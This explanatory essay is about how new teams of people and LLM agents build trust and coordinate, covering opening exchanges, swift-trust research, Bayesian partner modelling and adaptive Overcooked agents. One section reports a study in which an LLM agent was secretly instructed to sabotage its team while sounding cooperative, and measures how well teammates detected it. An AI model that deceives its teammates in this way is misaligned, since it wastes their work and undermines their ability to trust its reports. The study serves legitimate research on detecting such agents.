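The agent describes its limits in terms of access and tools because colleagues can easily check these. A claim to be "an expert in payments" would be harder to check and might lead Priya to review the code less carefully. The agent also needs to save the agreement somewhere it will look again. A pilot remembers the briefing later in the day, but an agent that starts a new session on Wednesday may have no information about the older orders unless they are in its notes or instructions.

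### What does an opening cost?

A question is worth asking at the start if the time it is likely to save exceeds the time it takes:

p × L > n × c

Here p is the chance that the assumption is wrong, L is the time lost if it is, n is the number of people who read the question, and c is the time each spends on it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent is wrong about pence and that fixing the mistake would take three hours. Asking would then save nine minutes on average. If six people each spend half a minute on the question, that takes three minutes in total, so the question is worth sending to all of them. If the chance of a mistake were only 1%, asking would save less than two minutes on average, so the agent should ask only Priya.

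Introductions among agents use tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. If every agent in a team of n sends a 200-token introduction to all the others, they read a total of 200 × n(n − 1) tokens. That is 4,000 tokens for five agents and 76,000 for 20. Many agents also reread their message history at each step, which multiplies the total. A large team would do better to keep introductions in a shared file and send messages only to the agents whose work is affected.

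### Guidelines from experts

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) offers 24 guidelines for agents, the people working with them, team designers and organisations. One is that agents should tell teammates early on what they can and can't do. Others are that people and agents should break down the task together, and that someone should correct an agent that strays from the team's goals. These fit the five subjects well, but they come from a mixture of opinion and research.

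The researchers began with a workshop of 15 specialists in AI and human-AI interaction, who watched a video of Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on the web. Participants thought an agent should state its capabilities at the start, consult the user when very uncertain, and get consent before risky actions. They also wanted a proper handover whenever control passes between a person and an agent.

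Yurrita and colleagues then reviewed 93 empirical papers about people working with language models and extracted 481 recommendations, many of them overlapping. This gives the guidelines some basis in research, but the papers' experiments didn't necessarily test the recommendations. Some were advice given in the papers. Others were the reviewers' inferences, such as a recommendation to give AI characters emotional intelligence, which they drew from interview-style findings. Probably few of the papers studied agents working as full team members, because such research was scarce and the reviewers had to broaden their search.

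Ten more experts judged the guidelines by imagining how they might prevent a failure involving a coding, legal, travel or health assistant. The researchers discarded one person's answers because their quality dropped, apparently from fatigue. The others considered all the guidelines relevant to the coding and legal cases but had doubts about some of them for travel and health, where it was less clear that there was a team. The experts found the guidelines sensible, but no teams used them, so the study didn't test whether they improve performance.

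Some experts also worried that people might rely too much on an agent that explains each step and lists its sources. A polished introduction could have the same effect, because colleagues might take a clear statement of what the agent can't do as a sign that it will do everything else correctly.

### Applying the transfer test

An opening exchange helps people fill the gaps that roles and procedures leave, and it shows them how their colleagues will respond. LLM agents can write and read such an exchange, but to benefit from it they also need to identify their own limits, keep a record of what the team agreed, and change course when someone objects. A designer can provide the record, but identifying limits and changing course depend more on the model.

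Some parts of an opening have been shown to help LLM agents work together. In the maze experiments, a first message from a strong model improved the work of two weak ones, and agents allocating repair slots did much better once they knew the release manager's priorities. In both cases, the agents gained something specific they could use immediately, such as a coordinate system or an order of priority.

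Stating capabilities is *plausible but untested*. It should help most in tasks like the *NestRL* recipes, where agents lost time finding out what their partners could do. But teams of LLM agents made poor use of their expert in the survival exercise even when the prompt named the expert, so hearing what a teammate is good at may not be enough. Inviting objections is also plausible but untested, and it may work differently with people, who might not expect a machine to take an objection seriously.

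None of these experiments compared teams that had a full opening exchange with teams that didn't. The paired coding jobs in *CooperBench* would suit that comparison, because messaging alone did not raise the success rate there. One group of pairs could start work immediately, a second could chat freely, and a third could cover the five subjects using the same number of tokens as the free chat. A fourth could receive the same facts in a file. If the third group beat the second, the content of the opening would probably be responsible. If the fourth did as well as the third, the agents would have needed the information but not the conversation. Researchers should test pairs of different models as well as pairs of copies, and count the total tokens used, since an opening that prevents a day of conflicting edits could save many times the tokens it uses.

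## When should members of a new team trust each other?

In a briefing, the captain can explain the plan to the first officer but can't prove competence. Similarly, the new agent on the refund project can't prove in an opening message that its code will work. Their teammates have to decide how far to rely on them before seeing them work. Trust usually grows with experience, but a temporary group may finish its job before that happens.

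### Trust from elsewhere

Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) argued in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* that members of temporary groups bring trust from other settings. A patient relies on an anaesthetist they have never met because hospitals train, select and sometimes dismiss anaesthetists. Kramer, who co-wrote the chapter, later said that people trust "the system of expertise" behind a role more than the person in it. Members then act as if they trusted each other, which encourages their colleagues to do the same.

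Members of a new team gain evidence about one another once work begins. *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* (Robert and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes swift trust, which exists before people interact, from knowledge-based trust, which comes from the interaction itself.

Thompson's *Swift trust* (2014), a review for Canada's defence research agency, sets out the conditions that the 1996 argument depends on. The group needs a clear goal, a deadline and a task that matters. Each member should have a clearly separate role and a skill that the others recognise as necessary. It helps if a respected leader visibly chose the members, because people who know nothing about each other can then rely on the leader's judgment.

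Members should also depend on each other to a moderate degree. If they hardly do, they have little need for trust, but if they depend on each other heavily and the risks are great, they have "too little data for too high stakes". Airline pilots seem to be an exception, since either could kill the other. Their licences and regular tests probably supply much of the data that other strangers lack.

Thompson points out that the theory doesn't specify which conditions matter most, or how long a group can last and still count as temporary. In one of its examples, directors hire the same experts for every film, so the team members aren't strangers.

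Quick judgments can also produce distrust. Thompson describes Canadian soldiers and civilian officials who worked together in Afghanistan. Some soldiers took the civilians' youth as a sign of inexperience, and the civilians felt they had to prove themselves before the soldiers would listen.

Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2020), in *How to create trust quickly*, compared seven possible sources of early trust by asking 172 project managers about their last completed project. The table shows how strongly each source predicted three kinds of trust, after allowing for the other sources and for project features such as size. A value of 0.5 means a rise of one standard deviation in the source went with a rise of half a standard deviation in trust. A dash means the link was not statistically significant.

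| Possible source | Trust in colleagues' ability | Trust in their goodwill | Trust in their integrity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear roles | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Expecting to work together again | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Good reputation | 0.16 | – | – |
| Seeking early signs of trustworthiness | 0.16 | – | – |
| Certificates and professional memberships | – | – | – |
| A generally trusting nature | – | – | – |
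| Acting as if trust already existed | – | – | – |

The result for clear roles supports the theory. The result for future work fits it less well, because the theory describes groups whose members don't expect to meet again. But Meyerson and colleagues also proposed that trust develops faster when workers come from a small pool, presumably because people at their next job would know if they had a bad reputation.

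The managers recalled their early trust and its possible causes after the project had ended, so a good outcome may have led them to remember both more favorably. Certificates may also matter more than the table suggests, because if nearly everyone on a project is qualified, qualifications can't explain why managers trusted some teams more than others.

### Soldiers who had just met

Ben-Shalom, Lehrer and Ben-Ari (2005), in *Cohesion during military operations*, observed Israeli combat units during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Commanders had put many of these units together for a short time from different arms of the military, and their components generally had no common background. Ben-Shalom and colleagues concluded that these "instant units" fought no less effectively, and that swift trust was important to how they worked. Military leaders, by contrast, have often assumed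 that soldiers fight well only alongside people they know.

Observation can show that such units functioned, but not how well the same soldiers would have done in a unit that had stayed together. It also can't easily separate trust from other explanations. The soldiers were under orders to cooperate, and many had presumably learned similar drills. Some components may have been small teams whose members knew each other well. The study is therefore better evidence that soldiers can fight beside strangers than that trust makes this possible.

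In 2011, Hyllengren and colleagues studied what makes Scandinavian military officers trust the leader of a temporary group. *Trust After Just 45 Seconds?* (Olsen and colleagues, 2020) reports that leadership was the most important influence on swift trust. The officers favoured leaders who listened, involved others and stayed calm. The study was qualitative and recorded what officers said earns their trust, and they might respond differently to a leader in an emergency.

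### Forty-five seconds at a burning car

Olsen and colleagues tested this by showing 280 adults, mostly students, a 45-second video of a night-time accident in which a car was on fire and people were missing in the water. A man at the scene asked the viewer for help. Depending on the version, he either gave orders or asked for suggestions, and he was either calm or visibly nervous. The researchers randomly assigned 70 people to each of the four combinations, then asked how much they trusted him and whether they would have followed his instructions.

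On a seven-point scale, viewers most trusted the calm man who gave orders. He scored 1.03 points higher than the calm man who asked for suggestions, 1.28 higher than the nervous man who gave orders, and 1.50 higher than the nervous man who asked for suggestions. Giving orders therefore raised trust by only about 0.2 points when the man was nervous.

This seems to contradict the Scandinavian officers' preference for leaders who listen. Olsen and colleagues suggest that experienced rescuers might also prefer to be consulted, whereas inexperienced bystanders want someone to tell them what to do. Time pressure probably matters too, because an officer preparing an operation has more time for discussion than a bystander at a fire.

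The experiment did not measure whether viewers were right to trust him, and a calm man with a bad plan might have scored just as well.

In *The effect of leadership, emotional stability, and expertise marker on swift trust*, Brodin, Fernlund and Prytz (2025) gave 93 people in Sweden a written version of a similar accident. In half the versions, the man wore a reflective vest that identified him as a trained volunteer responder. Readers again trusted the calm, directive man much more than the nervous man who asked for suggestions. The vest increased trust in the calm man and reduced it in the nervous one (p = 0.024 for the difference between these effects).

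People may expect more of someone in a vest and judge him more harshly when he seems unsure. But the vest made much less difference than the man's behaviour, and some readers may not have known what the vest meant. The study always combined nervousness with asking for suggestions, so it can't show which of the two clashed with the vest.

### When a little suspicion helps

If trust helps a team act quickly, that may be partly because members stop checking each other's work. *Team adaptation in dynamic environments* (Thommes, 2021) reports an experiment on this with 136 psychology students in 40 teams. Each team had a fire commander, a chemical specialist and a police officer, who knew different facts and had to combine them to limit the cost of a fire.

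Before they began, the students took a test on their own role and received false feedback. In half the teams, students heard that everyone had done well. In the others, each student heard that they had done well but that at least one teammate had made several mistakes. The teams then faced two routine fires and two with something new, such as a bomb threat. Coders listened to recordings and gave one point for sharing a fact, two for building on what someone had said and three for working out a new idea.

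Teams that received the discouraging feedback discussed the information more thoroughly. Thorough discussion was associated with better decisions in the unfamiliar emergencies but not in the routine ones. Similarly, in a study by Lowry and colleagues that Thommes describes, virtual teams that researchers had made distrustful did better than others on unfamiliar tasks but not on routine ones.

However, the feedback may not have worked by lowering trust. When the students rated their trust after the first team task, the teams that the feedback was meant to make distrustful scored slightly higher, at 5.56 out of 7 against 5.37. Thommes suggests that they had already revised their opinions by then. These teams may also have just done as they were told, because partway through the session the experimenter asked them to check their calculations more carefully. Their decisions were no better overall.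 The correlation between the feedback and performance in unfamiliar emergencies was only 0.02, so the benefit appears only in the feedback's indirect effect on performance through discussion.

Even so, the experiment suggests a way to reconcile swift trust with checking. A teammate's contribution is worth checking if

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that it is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the time an undetected mistake would cost, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose that a check takes one minute and catches 80% of mistakes, each of which would cost an hour. If a colleague makes mistakes in 1% of routine jobs, checking saves about half a minute on average and isn't worthwhile. If the same colleague is wrong 10% of the time on an unfamiliar job, it saves nearly five minutes.

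A team can therefore trust a member and still check some of that member's work. Role and training are good reasons to skip checks on jobs the training covered, but weaker reasons when the situation is new. If a fire spreads during the check, c is larger. Brodin and colleagues cite research linking brief verbal contact to more accurate swift trust, so a short conversation may help people estimate q.

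### What could vouch for an AI newcomer?

Strangers can rely on a pilot's licence because it belongs to one person, whose skills change slowly, and because a regulator can take it away. An AI agent's name is a much weaker basis for trust, because the developer may update the model and whoever runs the agent can change its instructions, tools or data access without changing the name. A certificate for an agent would have to cover the model, instructions, tools and data access together, and expire when any important part changed.

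A certificate for one task may also be weak evidence of ability at another. Airline pilots, for example, train for weeks on each new type of aircraft. gpt-4.1-mini could solve the mazes alone, so a certificate in route-finding would have been accurate, but it would still have misled anyone choosing a teammate.

A team can test an AI agent many times before it joins, which few teams could do with a human colleague. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests in a row. This chance falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 straight passes give 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 5% on tasks like those in the test. An agent might complete these tests overnight. The tests should include teammates like the ones the agent will have.

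A record of past work could serve as an agent's reputation, provided that the set-up hasn't changed. The prospect of working together again, which strongly predicted trust among project managers, is harder to replace. An agent that stops running when the job ends has no future work at stake, but the company that runs it does, so a contract that makes the company pay for mistakes might partly serve the same purpose.

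An AI agent's manner is a particularly poor guide to whether to trust it. Calm, decisive behaviour won trust at the burning car, but a language model can easily write calm, decisive instructions even when they are wrong. An impressive title could also backfire, as the vest did, if the agent then seemed unsure of itself.

### When robots stop answering

People trust machines they have just encountered, partly because of who supplies them. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people, most of whom had never worked with robots, to search a large room for imaginary gas leaks with two wheeled robots. The participants believed the robots were autonomous, but experimenters were steering them remotely. One participant explained in an interview that the university wouldn't have brought people in if it had thought the robots might fail.

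The participants found ten inspection points and needed a robot's help at five of them. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes. After a tablet warned of a possible communications problem, every call for help produced a message that the robot was unavailable.

Participants whose robots stopped responding trusted them significantly less afterwards than those whose robots kept responding. They also sent more messages, about 35 compared with 12, and took roughly two minutes longer to finish. Some thought the robots must be doing something more important, while others called them rude or selfish. One participant at first assumed a technical fault but began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four refusals.

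Trust seems to have partly recovered once the robots responded again. One participant described going back to "half trust", because the robots might cut out again. The questionnaires can't confirm this, because participants completed them only before and after the whole search. More encouragingly, participants who had lost contact completed an average of 4.4 joint inspections, compared with 4.9 for the others, a difference that was not significant. But they had no other way to finish those inspections, so they may have relied on the robots without trusting them.

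Most interviewees thought a proper explanation could repair trust. The experiment didn't compare different explanations, but it would be easy to have an agent say why it can't help and when it expects to be available.

An outage is also an unusually visible failure. If an LLM agent gives a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, its teammates may not notice the error and may keep trusting it.

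### Can LLM teams spot a bad member?

LLM agents also have to decide whether to trust each other. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested this in a four-player version of the cooking game Overcooked. Four copies of GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to serve as many soups as possible while talking in a shared chat. In most episodes, one copy had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time while sounding cooperative. It might promise one thing and do another, take over other players' jobs, or leave ingredients on inconvenient tables.

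The study covered 720 episodes. The table shows results with the ordinary instructions. An episode counts as naming the bad member if a teammate directed at least one correction at that member.

| Hidden behaviour | Soups served | Actions before a teammate raised a problem | Episodes that named the member | Episodes that named it and described the problem in one message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
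| None | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Breaks promises | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Takes over others' jobs | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Misplaces ingredients | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

The agents named the bad member in 88–97% of episodes, but this overstates how well they recognised it. Their instructions required them to address one player by name whenever the game detected a hold-up. With only four players, even an innocent one would probably have received a correction eventually. Heo and colleagues coded these messages only in teams that had a bad member, so there is no rate of false accusations for comparison.

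The last column is more informative. A teammate who misplaced ingredients did the most damage, and the others seldom worked out why soups were late. In 64 of 90 episodes, they repeated the same request without adding information. Teams coped better with a teammate who broke promises, often by having someone else do the job. In almost half of the corrective messages in those teams, agents announced a change to their own plans.

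Heo and colleagues conclude that a team recovers when a single message names the misbehaving member and describes the problem. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing three kinds of misbehaviour, and a problem that is easy to describe may simply be easier to work around.

They also told the agents to identify who was causing any breakdown and confront that player. In teams with no bad member, output fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0. In the chat logs, agents appear to mistake ordinary delays for someone's fault and interrupt each other to say so. This drop in output is the closest the study comes to measuring the harm from false accusations. In teams whose ingredients went missing, the same instruction raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8.

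On these figures, the instruction costs 3.0 soups in a sound team and gains 2.1 in a sabotaged one. If a share r of teams contains a saboteur of this kind, the instruction is worthwhile only if

2.1 × r > 3.0 × (1 − r)

which requires r to be above 59%. Few real groups are likely to be that bad. The gain is also less certain than the loss. Elsewhere in the study, the same sabotaged teams averaged 4.7 soups with ordinary instructions, as in the table, and by that measure the stronger instruction hardly helped.

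The bad member ran on the same model as its teammates and differed only in its hidden instructions, so a certificate for the model would have covered all four members.

### Applying the transfer test

Swift trust lets people start work before they have evidence about each other. It's reasonably safe among professionals because they have been trained and selected for their roles and risk losing their careers if they perform badly. An AI agent's role may be only a line in its prompt, so its title alone is not a good reason for people or other agents to trust it when it joins a team.

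It is *plausible but untested* that teams would do better if they based their trust on tests of the newcomer's whole set-up. Researchers could test this by giving some teams the newcomer's record on similar tasks and others only its title, then counting the mistakes each team missed and the unnecessary checks it made.

General suspicion is a poor substitute for evidence about teammates, at least among LLM agents, because it did so much harm in teams that had nothing wrong with them. Heo and colleagues suggest that monitoring should respond to signs of trouble, such as falling output or ingredients piling up in the wrong place. This is plausible but untested. Until someone tests it, a sensible precaution is to start an AI newcomer on jobs that are quick to check and easy to undo, then extend its freedom one kind of task at a time.

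## How can a newcomer learn teammates' habits while the work is under way?

After a few months together, colleagues know each other's habits, such as who goes quiet when overloaded and who starts the next job before finishing the last. Manuals and briefings don't cover these habits, so a newcomer has to learn most of them by watching while also doing the job. This knowledge may be of little help to people who are already well trained, so we need to check its value before asking how an AI agent could acquire it.

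### Does knowing the person add to knowing the job?

Submarine attack teams offer a fairly clean test, because their members know the same equipment and follow strict procedures. *Expert Teams* (Espevik, 2011) reports an experiment with all four attack teams from Norway's Ula-class submarines, each with six officers. Every team fought two 50-minute simulated battles, one with its own second in command and one with another team's. The four seconds in command scored almost identically on a test of the team's tasks and roles, so the visiting officer knew the job about as well as the usual one.

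Teams hit more targets and talked less with their own second in command than with a visitor in the post. With a visitor, the commander and the second in command said about 46% more to each other, including many more requests, while talk between the commander and the rest of the team rose by only 13%. In the last ten minutes, the teams faced a torpedo fault and an attack by an enemy submarine. Officers' heart rates increased significantly in this phase only when the second in command was a visitor.

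Four teams is a very small sample, and Espevik used lenient one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed test, the p-value for torpedo hits is about 0.09. Some of the communication findings are even weaker. For example, the published result for how often the second in command confirmed the commander's messages implies a one-tailed p-value of about 0.10, not below 0.05 as stated. Espevik also classified the officers' remarks personally, although software counted the hits.

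Two follow-up studies used naval cadets. Some had spent eight months in fixed teams of six, including a long voyage on a sailing ship, while others had little or no history together. In one study, 13 familiar and 15 unfamiliar teams, each split between two simulated ships, had to protect an oil tanker. The familiar teams reacted faster, made fewer mistakes and protected the tanker better, although the simulator was new to everyone. As the pace increased, members on the same ship also volunteered more information for each request they made. Extra training probably doesn't explain the results, because third-year cadets who had never worked together did no better than new ones.

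In the other study, 23 teams of three had to shoot down hostile aircraft and let friendly ones through. The familiar teams were no better in the first 20-minute session, but they improved over the next two while the unfamiliar teams did not. At first the familiar teams confirmed more of each other's messages, but they did so less as they learned the task. Knowing one another seems to have helped them learn a new task, perhaps because they could tell when a teammate was confused. This study had no third-year comparison group, so differences in training could account for part of the result.

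Knowing particular teammates therefore probably helps beyond knowing the job, even where procedures are strict. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the Air Force tanker crews who had flown together for a long time showed no advantage.

### Fifteen weeks of football

One study offers evidence on how quickly people acquire this knowledge. Researchers followed two newly formed teams of recreational footballers who played once a week for fifteen weeks, with thirteen matches in all. They tracked the players' movements up and down the pitch. As signs of coordination, they measured how closely teammates moved forward and back together, as a good line of defenders does, and how long a player took to readjust to a teammate's movement.

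Players moved in and out of coordination rapidly during matches. Over the fifteen weeks, their readjustment delays shortened slightly, but the number of coordinated groupings hardly increased. The researchers found no link between these improvements and the number of shots, the amount of possession or how often a team won the ball back. One match a week may be too little practice. The researchers also didn't compare these players with others who changed teams every week, so the players may have improved at football in general without learning much about their teammates.

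There are two main explanations of how players coordinate. The first is that they rely on shared mental models. For example, a midfielder who has learned that a certain winger likes to cut inside can pass there before the run begins. *Team Synergies in Sport* (2016) defends the second, direct perception. On this view, the midfielder sees the winger's body turn and a gap open, and passes into the gap without needing stored knowledge about the winger. Ecological psychologists call such opportunities for action affordances, and think practice makes players better at noticing the ones they share.

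One objection in the paper is that keeping track of who knows what throughout a match would take immense mental computation. This isn't very convincing, since a midfielder may need to predict only the two or three teammates who could receive the ball. A better objection is that much of the evidence for shared knowledge comes from what players say afterwards, which may not be what guided them at the time.

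In the football study, players' movements matched only briefly and in response to the game. This fits direct perception well, but players who knew each other's habits would also move together only when the situation called for it. Tracking data on when players coordinate therefore can't establish why they do.

A better test would show players video clips of a teammate and of a stranger with a similar style, and ask where each will pass. Some clips would stop just before the pass, and others much earlier, before the passer's movements showed where the ball would go. Stored knowledge should help players predict their teammate's passes even in the clips that stop early. An advantage only in the clips that stop later would fit either explanation, since players may have learned to read that teammate's movements. The researchers could also give some players false information about the teammate's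 habits, which should mislead them only if they rely on stored knowledge.

The oil tanker study is some evidence for stored knowledge. The cadets on one ship couldn't see those on the other, yet familiar teams sent more information between ships as the pace increased, and unfamiliar teams did not. However, the cadets could hear each other, and Espevik suggests they may have noticed from a teammate's tone of voice that help was needed.

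Both explanations could be partly right. *Shared Mental Models*, a study of elite handball, favours the first but also treats distinct body movements as crucial to coordination. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, AI agents in two simple grid games saw a noisy signal of what their teammate wanted. Training them to predict the teammate's actions helped more when the signal revealed less. This suggests that a partner model, an agent's estimate of how a teammate behaves, is most useful when the teammate's intentions are hard to see.

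### Estimating what kind of partner you have

The standard way to build a partner model assumes that every partner belongs to one of a limited number of types. It has four steps:

1. List the types. For each one, the agent needs to know how likely the partner is to take each action in a given situation.
2. Give each type a starting probability. If the agent knows nothing about its partner, designers commonly make all the types equally likely.
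3. Watch what the partner does and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. Choose the action with the best average result across the types, weighted by their probabilities. Then return to step 3.

Bayes' rule for step 3 is

b′(k) = b(k) × L(k) / Σ b(j) × L(j)

Here b(k) is the old probability of type k, b′(k) is the new one, and L(k) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed action if the partner is type k. The sum runs over every type j.

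Suppose an agent joins a partner in a kitchen, and the partner is equally likely to be a cook or a washer. At each step, the partner either fetches an onion or goes to the sink. A cook fetches an onion with probability 0.8. A washer does so with probability 0.2. The agent sees the partner fetch an onion twice.

| | Probability of cook | Probability of washer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
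| After one onion | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After two onions | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The first update is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The second starts from 0.8 and gives 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.94. Each onion multiplies the odds of a cook by four, from 1:1 to 4:1 and then 16:1. A trip to the sink would divide them by four.

If the agent washes dishes, the pair will serve ten soups if the partner is a cook but only two if the partner is a washer, because nobody would be cooking. If the agent divides its time between the two jobs, they will serve seven either way. If the partner is a cook with probability b, washing yields 10b + 2(1 − b) soups on average. That is 6 at the start, so the agent should divide its time. After one onion it is 8.4, so the agent should wash.

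Longer tasks have too many possible futures to work out like this. According to Mirsky and colleagues, many programs instead simulate a large number of possible continuations, using the types to generate the partner's moves.

The calculation also assumes that each action is independent evidence. If the recipe needs two onions, anyone who fetched the first would probably fetch the second, so the second trip adds little evidence, and the agent would become too confident by counting both trips equally.

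### The partner who fits no type

Bayes' rule compares the types on the list with one another. It doesn't check whether any of them describes the partner well.

Suppose the partner in the kitchen chooses between the onions and the sink by tossing a coin. The agent still counts every onion as evidence that the partner is a cook, and every trip to the sink as evidence that the partner is a washer. After 20 actions, the two counts will be equal only about 18% of the time. The other 82% or so of the time, they will differ by at least two, which is enough to make the agent at least 94% sure of one type, even though the partner is neither.

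A partner who strictly alternates between the two jobs is perfectly predictable, but the agent would never notice the pattern. Its estimate of the probability that the partner is a cook would keep moving between 0.5 and 0.8.

One remedy is to add an "unknown" type that is equally likely to do either job. Suppose the agent gives this type a 10% chance at the start and splits the rest equally between cook and washer. After ten alternating actions, the unknown type's probability rises to about 51%. The agent still can't predict the next action, but it has good reason to doubt the other types and to divide its own time between the jobs.

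### From robot soccer to learned partner models

Much of the research on this method has been about building a better list of types. Mirsky and colleagues report that programmers often wrote the types by hand at first. One project instead took its types from programs that many students had written for an assignment, which probably gave a more realistic variety of odd habits.

RoboCup, a robot soccer competition, set up a Drop-in Challenge to develop and test robots that could play with teammates they didn't know. Real soccer is harder to model than the kitchen example because positions and speeds vary continuously, so a robot almost never sees exactly the same situation twice. A program called PLASTIC-Policy therefore searches its records of earlier play with several teams for similar situations. For each team, it finds the recorded situation most like the one a moment ago and compares what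 happened next with what has just happened on the pitch. The closer the match, the more likely the current teammates are to resemble that team. A later program, AATEAM, uses a neural network to analyze a whole sequence of play instead of a single moment.

More recent methods often drop the list. A neural network summarises a partner's behaviour as a set of numbers, so a new partner can fall between those the agent has met before. This helps with slightly unusual partners, but the agent may still struggle with a kind of partner missing from its training. *NestRL* tested agents built with five existing methods and trained only with partners that never changed their behaviour. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time with such partners, but only 35–56% of the time with partners that adapted to them.

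### When should a new belief interrupt a plan?

An agent can correctly work out what its partner is doing and still fail to act on it. For example, an agent that has started washing dishes may finish washing them even after it sees its partner head for the sink too, because that was its plan. But if it reconsidered its plan after every surprise, it would seldom finish anything.

In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) built an LLM agent that learns its partner's habits while playing a version of Overcooked. A small program, separate from the language model, estimates which skill the partner is currently using, such as chopping or washing. It calculates how likely each action is under a given skill from what the agent itself would do if it were using that skill. Its starting probabilities depend on how often the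 partner has used each skill so far, with one added to every count so that none starts at zero.

The agent interrupts its current task only if

ℓ < θ and b ≥ Γ

where ℓ is the probability of the partner's recent actions if the agent's best guess is right, b is the probability it gives that guess, and θ and Γ are thresholds that the designer sets. The guess must also have stayed the same for several updates, and the agent mustn't have interrupted itself very recently. These conditions stop it from reacting to a single odd movement.

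In the kitchen example, suppose the agent is 94% sure its partner is a cook. It checks the partner's last two actions, with θ at 0.05 and Γ at 0.75. The partner goes to the sink. Together with the onion before it, this has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a cook, so the agent carries on, now 80% sure. The partner then goes to the sink again. Two sink trips in a row have a probability of only 0.04 for a cook, so the agent stops and makes a new plan.

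The agent has to run this check before it updates its belief. Otherwise its best guess might already have changed to "washer", which would make the trips to the sink look normal, and the agent would carry on with a plan meant for a cook. The check must also be limited to a short stretch of behaviour. Even a cook who fetched an onion every time would fall below the threshold after 14 actions, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04.

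Goel and colleagues compared their agent with ProAgent, an earlier LLM agent that doesn't revise its beliefs in this way. In an open kitchen, both identified the partner's skill correctly nearly four times out of five. But even when ProAgent identified the skill correctly, it chose or continued an unhelpful task 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent. ProAgent also duplicated its partner's work twice as often as the new agent did.

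The researchers then tried using the estimate in two ways. With partners who preferred plating and washing, the agent scored 1,080 on average without it. Adding it to the language model's prompt raised the average to 1,190. Using it only to decide when to interrupt and think again gave 1,405, and doing both gave 1,533. Scores varied a lot between runs, but the estimate seems to have been more useful for deciding when to think again than as extra information for the model.

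Frequent reconsideration worked about as well in the same kitchen but took far more planning:

| When the agent made a new plan | Average score | New plans per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the partner contradicted its estimate | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43 |
| When the partner finished a skill or held a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |
| When a second language model advised it | 1,480 | 119 |

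The selective rule scored lower than planning every ten steps when partners preferred chopping and cooking (337 versus 515), perhaps because the agent reconsidered too rarely.

Better timing also couldn't make up for poor planning. In kitchens where neither partner could finish a dish alone, the agent scored almost nothing. In seven of nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, at least one of two conventionally trained agents outscored the agent. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 made little difference overall. All the partners were simulated, and the researchers wrote the list of skills by hand, so a partner with an unlisted skill could still mislead the agent.

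### When both partners adapt

In the cases so far, the partner's behaviour has not depended much on what the newcomer does. But people adjust to newcomers too, and this can make coordination harder. The two robots in the aisle that copied each other never passed cleanly because each responded to what the other did last time, and by the time it acted, the other had changed as well.

Hesitation can help. Suppose that two robots have chosen different sides, and that each switches before the next meeting with probability s. They will then pass cleanly only if exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability

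2s(1 − s)

If two teammates both always switch, the chance that exactly one of them switches at a given meeting is zero. If each switches 90% of the time, the chance is 18%, and they will need between five and six more meetings on average for it to happen. If each switches half the time, they will need two on average. It is better if they agree that one leads and the other follows, since that works at the next meeting.

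According to *NestRL*, Loftin and Oliehoek showed in 2022 that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated games of this kind. They suggested a hierarchy in which some agents learn to anticipate how others adapt. *NestRL* implements this in a version of Overcooked where partners must choose the same recipe without talking.

The training has three levels. The first is a set of simple programs that each make one recipe whatever happens. The researchers train a second group of agents with these programs, then stop training that group. Finally, they train the newcomer with the second group. These agents still respond to what the newcomer does during play, but they can't invent a private code with it because only the newcomer is still learning.

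Agents in the second group learned to wait and see which recipe their partner wanted, and they chose after their fixed partner did in 85.5% of episodes. The newcomer learned that such partners wait, so it usually chose first. When it did, its partner adopted the same recipe 84% of the time.

When partners could make only some of the recipes, the newcomer learned to test them by picking up one ingredient and holding it. Partners who could use that ingredient typically fetched the matching one after 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't. If the first ingredient was wrong for the partner, the newcomer switched to a suitable one 61% of the time. A newcomer can therefore prompt informative behaviour from a partner instead of waiting for it.

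Retraining the five existing methods with adaptive partners raised their success rates from 35–56% to 68–92%. Three of them then outperformed the *NestRL* agent, which reached 82%.

The LLM agent in the same study, which ran on GPT-6.1 without special training, succeeded 89% of the time when every partner could make every recipe, slightly more often than the *NestRL* agent. When partners differed in what they could make, the LLM agent succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 77% for *NestRL*.

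This comparison favours *NestRL* in some ways. Its agent had trained with 30 partners that had the same three sets of abilities as the partners in the test. The LLM agent had only a summary of earlier episodes. It also couldn't ask its partner which recipes the partner could make, although in most workplaces it could ask. Still, when an agent can't ask, general knowledge seems to be a poor substitute for practice at finding out what partners can do.

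The *NestRL* agent also did well with people. In a study of 25 participants, human-agent pairs delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with *NestRL* and 52.0% with PACE, an existing method (p = 0.024). Over five episodes with the same person, performance improved with *NestRL* and stayed flat with PACE. Participants also felt less rushed with *NestRL* and rated it more adaptive.

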